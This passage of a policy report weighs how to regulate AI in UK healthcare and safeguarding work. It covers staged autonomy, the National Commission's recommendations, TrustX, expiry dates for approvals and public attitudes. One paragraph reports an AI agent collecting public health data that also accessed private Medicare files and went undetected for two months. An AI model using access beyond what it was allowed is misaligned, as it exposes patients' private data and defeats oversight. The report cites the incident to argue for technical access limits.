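The council could test a ranking model much faster, because it would only need to check whether urgent referrals moved up the queue. It should also record how long the urgent referrals at the bottom waited.

### Staged autonomy and the National Commission

Under staged autonomy, a system starts with close supervision and gains more freedom as evidence builds up. Utah's prescribing pilot follows this pattern.

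The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants something similar for the UK. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the commission in September 2025, and the commission published its recommendations a year later. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's plan for staged authorisation to L-plates for learner drivers. New models would work under close supervision and tight limits until they had proved safe in real use. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, publicly searchable safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

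HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that early versions could go to healthcare providers that can show they are ready for them. The commission also wants contracts to divide responsibility between supplier and provider, so that frontline staff do not carry all of it. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026), members had discussed accrediting providers in tiers at a meeting in March, but the chair stressed that the proposals were not under active development.

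Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) reports that the commissioners wanted AI agents to prove themselves before taking on riskier tasks, as health professionals do. They welcomed a proposal to base regulation on how autonomously an agent works, but asked for more research on other factors. They seem right to look beyond autonomy, because a reminder system can run entirely on its own and do little harm.

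The comparison with professionals has limits, because a supplier can replace an approved model within days, while a doctor is still the same person after qualifying. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes the commission's answer, a "predetermined change control plan" in which the manufacturer lists planned changes and explains how it will test them. Under any such plan, a switch such as Tessa's, from scripted answers to generative AI, should need approval.

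Staged schemes can also make full autonomy look like the natural goal. In *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), PHTI, an American health technology institute, describes four levels: assistive, semi-autonomous, supervised autonomy and fully autonomous. PHTI argues that AI will deliver its full value only by moving towards the top two, though most commercial products are still in the bottom two. A service can instead set a maximum level for each task and decide in advance what would move a system back down, such as a missed disclosure of abuse.

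The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that accepting them does not change the law immediately. The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a scheme for testing AI medical devices under the regulator's supervision, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

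These reforms may not cover much safeguarding work, because they mainly concern medical devices. A council's model for ranking referrals probably isn't a medical device, since it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. So the L-plates might never apply to a scribe that left out the man's remark about the bath.

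### TrustX and limits on agents

A trust that wants to use an agent may get some help from TrustX, a testing scheme for the NHS and social care. Digital Health's *Initiative launched for the safe use of agentic AI* (2025) lists its partners as Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a University of Cambridge laboratory, the Responsible AI Institute and The King's Fund, a health policy charity. TrustX aims to test how agents behave in real situations, interact with other technology and change over time. It plans to award a "trusted AI technology" badge to systems it has verified and continues to monitor.

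Founders of several healthcare AI companies support TrustX. They know how the products work, but they also stand to benefit from a badge their own products can earn. A badge also could not show whether a trust has a nurse free to respond when a patient discloses abuse.

Some limits on agents need to be technical. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data also accessed private files containing general data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI did not detect this until August. An agent that sends reminders should therefore have no access to safeguarding records, rather than access with an instruction not to use it.

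### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces somebody to look at a rule again, but its effect depends on whether the rule permits or bans a tool. Staff must stop using a tool when permission expires unless somebody renews it, but they may start using one when a ban expires, even if nobody has checked whether it is safe. The order blocking ChatGPT in Victorian child protection could lapse in this way. For a dangerous use, it is safer to set a review date and keep the ban in force until somebody decides to lift it.

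Swansea Bay's draft policy would be valid for three years, with an earlier review if the law changes. That period applies to the policy, not to each tool approved under it. Three years would be a long time to approve a tool that its supplier may update every month. A service could make each approval expire after a year, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or a patient is harmed.

### Public attitudes

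Most people in the UK feel uneasy about AI in clinical care. Clark and colleagues include a poll of 2,093 adults from March 2026, which asked people to choose the feeling closest to their own about the NHS using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment:

- 39 per cent were anxious about whether it was safe and accurate;
- 24 per cent were concerned that healthcare would feel less human;
- 16 per cent were reassured that it could help professionals make better decisions;
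- 12 per cent were excited about the future of healthcare;
- 6 per cent were indifferent.

Women were more likely than men to choose anxiety (46 per cent against 31 per cent).

The MHRA reports a more favourable result from the National Commission's work with more than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and developers. The commission found broad public support for AI in healthcare, provided there were strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is in use. The two results are compatible, because people can feel anxious about AI and still accept it under conditions. The Health Foundation, a charity, also held workshops for the commission with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants made accuracy their top priority and regarded human oversight as a critical condition.

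HTN reports that 73 per cent of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that current regulation was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, between 77 and 88 per cent, depending on the group, thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The 761 respondents chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of the wider public.

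These findings are a reason not to leave AI unsupervised, but they do not favour a fixed ban over conditional permission, since both can require human oversight. They also concern healthcare in general, so they may not cover worries specific to safeguarding. For example, a patient whose partner reads her messages may worry less about whether a diagnosis is accurate than about what appears on her phone.

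### Three tasks under each rule

| Rule | Sending a reminder | Ranking referrals for staff to read | Closing a referral unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban | Staff check or send every reminder | Staff read in date order, and urgent cases may wait | Staff read every referral |
| Committee approval | One approval covers the template and timing | The committee sets a deadline for reading every referral | The committee refuses without strong evidence about missed abuse |
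| Permission by task | Allowed if patients cannot reply freely | Allowed if staff read the whole queue | Forbidden |
| Supervised pilot | A short test looks for wrong dates and numbers | Staff compare the ranking with their own view of urgency | Software marks referrals, and staff still read them all |
| Staged autonomy | Automatic sending after a short test | Staff see the ranking only after a shadow test | The software stays at the marking stage |
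| Expiry date | Review when the system changes | Permission lapses after a year or when the model changes | The ban has a review date but stays in force meanwhile |

In most clinics, it is enough to approve the template for reminders once. The person approving it should consider who else might read the message. Even an accurate text could put a patient in danger if it names a domestic abuse clinic and her partner sees it. "You have an appointment on Tuesday at 10" is safer, and a clinic that provides sensitive care may need to ask each patient whether to send anything at all.

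A ban on using AI to rank referrals would give up a real benefit if the queue is long, but little if staff already read every referral on the day it arrives. A council with a backlog could combine a shadow test, a deadline for reading each referral, and permission that lapses after a year. It should also have staff read a random sample from the bottom of the queue early, and stop using the ranking if they keep finding urgent referrals there.

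A fixed ban is the best rule on closing referrals that no person has read. UK data protection law already makes these closures hard to justify, so the ban would forbid little that a council could safely do. The most plausible exception is an exact duplicate, such as a form a nurse submitted twice by mistake. Simple software can match the two copies without judging risk, and the original stays in the queue for a social worker to read.
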